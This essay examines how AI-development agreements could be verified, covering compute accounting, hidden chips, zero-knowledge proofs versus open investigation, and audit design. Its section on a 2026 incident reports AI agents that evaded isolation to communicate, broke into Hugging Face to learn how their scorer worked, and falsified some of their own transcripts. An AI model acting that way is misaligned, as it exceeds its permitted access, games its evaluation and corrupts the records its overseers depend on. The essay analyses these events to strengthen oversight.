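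Retrofitting could be faster. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Seventeen months later, the taxonomy still classed FlexHEG as having no working prototype. Lack of money may be part of the reason, since FlexHEG research received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data-centre computation as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

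*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts verification options into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check both known and hidden clusters, so one could catch what another missed. The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. The three technical layers can probably be circumvented until research advances. Chip features are also the hardest to fix, because replacing four million H100s that had a security flaw would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Taps and sensors can be added to existing machines, but a precise account might need millions of devices, one per chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

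For the next few years, compute accounting looks realistic for thresholds well above 10^25 FLOP or for operators who cooperate. No measurement demonstrated so far could support a claim that a hostile operator has left less than 0.3% of its chip-hours unexplained.

### Chips that nobody registered

Even a perfect account of how the listed chips were used doesn't cover chips missing from the list. About 800 H100s, which would fill 100 ordinary servers, could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 800 chips would be around 0.05% of that year's shipments.

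Random checks can reveal that registered chips are missing. Suppose the register lists 2 million chips and the owners have secretly moved 800 of them. An inspector who asks to see 7,500 chips chosen at random from the register has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. These checks can't detect chips that were never registered, because the inspector chooses only from the register.

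A zero-knowledge proof can't help with undeclared chips, because no file a developer has would let anyone confirm that there are no chips in a warehouse somewhere else. The regulator has to look for signs of the chips themselves, and its findings, unlike a proof, won't have a stated error probability.

Sales records are the best place to start because so few companies make advanced chips. If factories report a million chips and the register lists 998,000, the missing 2,000 could perform two and a half runs at the threshold every year. The comparison has to include scrap, because if a factory writes off 1% of a million finished chips, the regulator has to trust that 10,000 were destroyed. Customs data can reveal unusual trade routes through third countries. These checks don't work well for chips sold before the register began or for factories controlled by the government under suspicion.

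Electricity use and heat can expose a large data centre but are less useful for finding a small one. Eight hundred H100s at 700 watts each draw about 560 kilowatts before cooling, which would not stand out at many industrial sites. An operator could also spread the chips over several buildings. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres.

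Intelligence agencies can look for hidden clusters without the suspect's cooperation, by intercepting messages or recruiting sources. Other countries may find an agency's conclusions hard to check, especially if the agency won't reveal how it reached them.

Whistleblowers can report what no register contains. The number of people listed in public credits for frontier models ranges from 287 for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, to 1,254 for Gemini. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. All visits would last equally long, so that a person who reported something would not stand out. Staff could also look at their employer's declarations on a screen that neither side's representative can see. An engineer who had worked on an undeclared cluster could then notice that it was missing.

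A government could still limit a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team. That will become easier if AI systems take over more of the engineering, although builders, electricians and guards would still know about the data centre.

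## Fixed questions versus open investigation

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to answer only a question that both sides agreed on beforehand. Whistleblowers can report things that nobody thought to ask about, and regulators often learn what to ask by looking through records. Anyone designing a compliance system around proofs therefore has to decide how freely regulators may search records as well.

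### The case for fixed questions

In 2018 TargetSmart, a data firm that works for Democratic campaigns, sued an investment firm that had approached it about a possible deal. During the talks, TargetSmart had shared program code, client information and vendor agreements. Its complaint alleged that the investment firm represented TargetSmart's main competitor and leaked the information to that competitor. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to show the risk of having to disclose many facts to prove one. TargetSmart had a confidentiality agreement, but such agreements only offer damages after a leak, and leaks are hard to prove.

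An official who studies a developer's training logs will still know its methods after taking a job at a competitor, even if the official keeps every promise. A zero-knowledge proof that total compute was at most 10^25 FLOP doesn't reveal those methods.

Fixed questions also limit abuse by the regulator. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, want public bodies to fix their decision rules before they know whom the rules will affect, so that nobody can design a rule to disadvantage a particular person. Similarly, a regulator with an unlimited right to search could go through the files of an AI developer that had criticised the government until it found some breach. It could not do this if it had to ask every developer the same short list of questions.

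Writing a predicate also forces someone to make the rule exact. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of DNA analysis software used by New York City's medical examiner. The regulator approved the software without defining what counted as the same software, so unidentified employees apparently decided which changes needed new approval. The regulator would have had to decide this itself before the laboratory could prove that it ran the approved program. Kroll and colleagues add that when a law is vague, the programmer who turns it into code fills the gaps, usually without policy expertise or accountability to voters.

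Zero-knowledge proofs can also constrain governments. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a proof of concept for checking claims about law-enforcement software in criminal cases without revealing the software. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to hold agencies to secret rules about access to encrypted data. An AI regulator could also prove that it picked developers for inspection by a rule it had committed to earlier, without revealing how to avoid being picked.

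Kroll and colleagues answer the objection that good oversight needs all the facts by arguing that courts manage without them. Judges exclude hearsay, illegally obtained evidence and some classified material. The comparison is imperfect, because police and lawyers have usually seen that evidence before a judge excludes it, whereas a regulator that receives only proofs never sees the underlying material.

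### The case for looking

Nobody can write a predicate for a harm they have not imagined. Bamberger and colleagues favour wider use of zero-knowledge proofs, but accept that disclosing less may prevent "serendipitous, unanticipated discoveries" and make mistakes harder to find. For instance, US law bars lenders from using characteristics such as race in their decisions. A lender could comply by never collecting data on race and proving that its records contain none. The regulator would then lack the data to find out whether the lender's other criteria disadvantaged one group.

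Fixing the question early also makes errors hard to correct. Bamberger and colleagues call this "stickiness" and suggest that users of proofs build in alerts and opportunities to revisit a procedure when it gives an unexpected result. But someone has to notice that the result is unexpected, and an official who receives only a "yes" may have no reason to question it.

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need the model's weights and internal calculations, which allow stronger attacks on its safeguards, and information about how the developer built and tested it. Kroll and colleagues had already described black-box testing as the least powerful way to examine ordinary software.

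Proofs can go beyond black-box tests. ZkAudit's proofs, for example, cover functions of the weights and training data. But the auditor has to choose the function without having seen either, while an auditor with direct access can follow up an odd result with a different test. Casper and colleagues also thought that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the security risk of deeper access low. Those safeguards would reduce leaks, but a hostile regulator could still search for anything it could use against the developer.

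Deeper access also helps a regulator judge whether a compute limit addresses the danger, a question that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats as separate from compliance. A developer that proves only its compute totals gives the regulator no evidence about what its models do.

### Volkswagen's cars on the road

US regulators used to approve diesel cars based largely on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that detected the test and reduced emissions properly only during it. If Volkswagen had offered a zero-knowledge proof that its cars stayed within the emissions limit during the test, the proof would have been valid and the statement true, even though the cars emitted more on the road.

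In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit that commissioned the work, expected American diesel cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. But the Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, in one case as much as 35 times the limit. California's regulator followed up with its own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests.

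The Volkswagen case is good evidence against relying on one fixed test, but weaker evidence for opening company files. The researchers became suspicious without seeing Volkswagen's internal files. They measured the same pollutants as the laboratory did, but under conditions that Volkswagen had not prepared for. Europe has since added a road test to its approval rules, so a car's emissions on the road are now a fixed question too.

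Outsiders can examine a publicly available AI model in much the same way, but not one that the developer uses only internally.

### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a set of hacking exercises for AI agents, and some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

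METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built. About 700 of them joined the attack.

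A compute predicate would not have covered these messages, and the operation count would not have revealed them. OpenAI says that it had not enabled communication between agents in many of the environments it used for earlier training runs, but that the agents found ways to communicate anyway. If asked about the agents' settings, a developer in this position could have given a truthful but misleading proof that communication was off.

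Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. From these they concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. It is hard to see how anyone could have written a predicate in advance to test for that motive.

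The investigators' questions also changed as they read. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators returned once to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and again to receive a more complete set of transcripts. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

However, people who look at records may not act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. METR's own review was also limited, because it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the relevant activity.

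Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A commitment to those transcripts would have prevented OpenAI from changing them later, but it would not have revealed the agents' falsifications. Logs of an agent's behaviour therefore need to come from a system that the agent can't alter.

OpenAI set the range of dates for the investigation and kept its own investigation process and planned remedies out of scope. It could also remove non-public information from the published report, and allowed that report only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it also says that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future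 affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and editing.

A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies would not agree to this, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. This seems right, because although METR learned a great deal by invitation, a developer with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

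### How follow-up questions use up privacy

An investigation is productive because the investigator can choose each question after seeing the previous answer, but this freedom also makes it intrusive, even if every answer is only yes or no.

Suppose a regulator knows that a run used between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and the true total is 3.8 × 10^25. The regulator uses the halving method described earlier, taking midpoints on a logarithmic scale. After n answers, the top of the range divided by the bottom is

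100^(1/2^n)

| Questions answered | Range that contains the total | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 100 |
| 1 | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.16 to 5.62 × 10^25 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 3.65 to 4.22 × 10^25 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 3.79 to 3.92 × 10^25 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.786 to 3.803 × 10^25 | 1.0045 |

Ten answers fix the total to within about 0.5%.

The regulator learns much less if it has to name all ten thresholds before it gets any answers. Ten thresholds divide the original range into only eleven bands. If the thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the top of each band is about 1.5 times the bottom, so the regulator knows the total only to within about 50%. The number of questions is the same in both cases, so nearly all the extra precision comes from choosing each threshold after seeing the earlier answers.

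How much deciding the questions in advance protects depends on the type of question. The regulator could ask for the total one binary digit at a time, which would leave almost nothing protected. Someone therefore has to review what the answers to the whole list would reveal together.

### Designs in between

An **approved list of questions** is the simplest compromise. The regulator publishes the list, and developers and outside experts can object before it takes effect. For compute, the list could cover only thresholds with legal consequences, such as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator would learn which of three bands a total is in. New questions would go through the same process and apply to every developer. This preserves most of the protection against fishing, but it is slow, and a list drafted in June 2026 would probably not have included a question about message boards.

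A **query budget** lets the regulator choose its questions but limits how many it can ask. Bamberger and colleagues mention a proposal by two legal scholars to cap the number of government searches because new technology has made surveillance data so easy to produce. With a budget of three adaptive questions, the regulator in the example could only narrow the total to a range whose top is 1.78 times its bottom. All regulators would have to share one budget, since two agencies with five questions each could combine their answers. Trivial and intrusive questions would also count equally against the budget. A budget suits routine checks better than investigations, because a developer under real suspicion would benefit if the regulator ran out of questions.

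**Random full audits** can turn up things the regulator did not anticipate. The regulator picks a developer, a run or a week at random and examines everything in its record. Kroll and colleagues explain that random selection makes it harder for the target to prepare, but that an official might secretly redraw until a preferred target came up. They propose combining random values from several sources, including one the official committed to beforehand and one from the person affected. If the regulator and the developer each supplied a value in this way, neither could control the result.

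Audits of this kind are better at deterring repeated breaches than at catching a single one. If a developer makes 20 runs a year and the regulator opens two, each run has a 10% chance of inspection. A fine would have to be at least ten times the gain from a breach to deter a developer who cared only about money. Opening four random weeks of records each year would have had about an 8% chance of including the week when the Hugging Face attack peaked. Honest developers also have to expose their secrets whenever they are selected.

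**Committing now and opening on suspicion** spares them this. The developer commits to its records as it creates them and reveals nothing unless an investigation begins. Balan and colleagues describe how a provider could open such a commitment to show a regulator that it had behaved honestly. Kroll and colleagues describe how a court could order a decision-maker to reveal a hidden policy and check that nobody had replaced it since the commitment was made. If the commitment is a Merkle root, the developer can reveal one week's records and keep the rest of the year's hidden.

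This design seems the most promising of the four because it preserves evidence from before anyone was suspicious, but it preserves only what the developer recorded. A developer that had committed only to the log of operations needed to prove a compute total would have had no agent messages to open in July. Record-keeping rules therefore have to cover more than the records needed to prove the predicates. For a developer testing agents, they should include transcripts, traffic between agents, security alerts and how staff decided to respond to those alerts.

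### Staged access and who decides

The designs work better together than alone. A regulator could proceed in stages:

1. Every developer answers the approved questions with proofs and commits to the wider record.
2. If a proof fails, or a credible report raises a doubt, the regulator asks follow-up questions within a budget.
3. If the doubt remains, the developer opens specified parts of the record in a secure room.
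4. After a serious incident, investigators can read everything from the relevant period and ask to extend it if the evidence leads elsewhere.

METR's recommendations would fit the last two stages. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious misbehaviour by agents, and these could take weeks or months. Narrower initial inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner, such as which models were involved and which safeguards were active.

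The EU's AI Act already provides legal authority for some of these stages. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request.

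The Commission makes these decisions itself, although a company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. This is quick, but it lets the investigator decide how far the investigation goes. For the most sensitive records, a judge or an independent panel should decide, after reading the regulator's written reasons. If waiting would be dangerous, the regulator could open a limited part of the record and justify this to the panel afterwards. The panel would need technical advice, which Kroll and colleagues suggest getting from court-appointed experts called special masters.

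The developer should be able to object, but not to veto the opening. Otherwise it could refuse whenever the record was incriminating.

Rival states are unlikely to accept each other's courts. Each could instead store an encrypted copy of its record with a neutral custodian and split the decryption key among the two states and a third party, so that any two of the three could open it. If its rival refused, a state could open the rival's record only by persuading the third party. This would work only if both states trusted the third party and the encrypted copy was complete.

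### When the record is missing

A commitment can't bring back a deleted file. If the developer can't produce data that match the published value, the regulator knows something is wrong, but not whether the developer lied, destroyed evidence or had a disk failure.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the developer and assume the worst about the missing contents. American civil courts can already presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party who lost it, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it, which is hard to prove. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. It adds that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. A rule for AI could likewise make missing records a procedural violation,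 and presume a more serious breach only where there was evidence of deliberate deletion.

If records of a compute total are missing, the regulator could assume the worst, which is that the developer's chips ran at their theoretical peak for the whole period. This would be harsh on an honest developer, because a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation would count as 1.5 × 10^25 and exceed the European threshold. It would also give developers a strong reason to keep backups. If agent messages are missing, the regulator has no comparable number to assume and would have to work out what happened from other evidence.

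The penalty for losing a record must be at least as high as the penalty for any violation it might reveal, or a guilty developer would do better to delete it. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face the same maximum fine for withholding requested information as for breaking their other obligations: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a record might also expose a developer to criminal charges or a treaty dispute, and the developer could then prefer to pay even the maximum fine.

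Some deletions are legitimate. Privacy law may require a company to erase users' conversations, and storing every version of a large model's weights would be impractical. The rules should therefore set a retention period for each type of record and require the developer to log what it deletes and why. Text logs are much smaller than weights, so a custodian could keep an encrypted copy of them from the day the developer made the commitment. The custodian would have to test regularly that the copy could still be decrypted.
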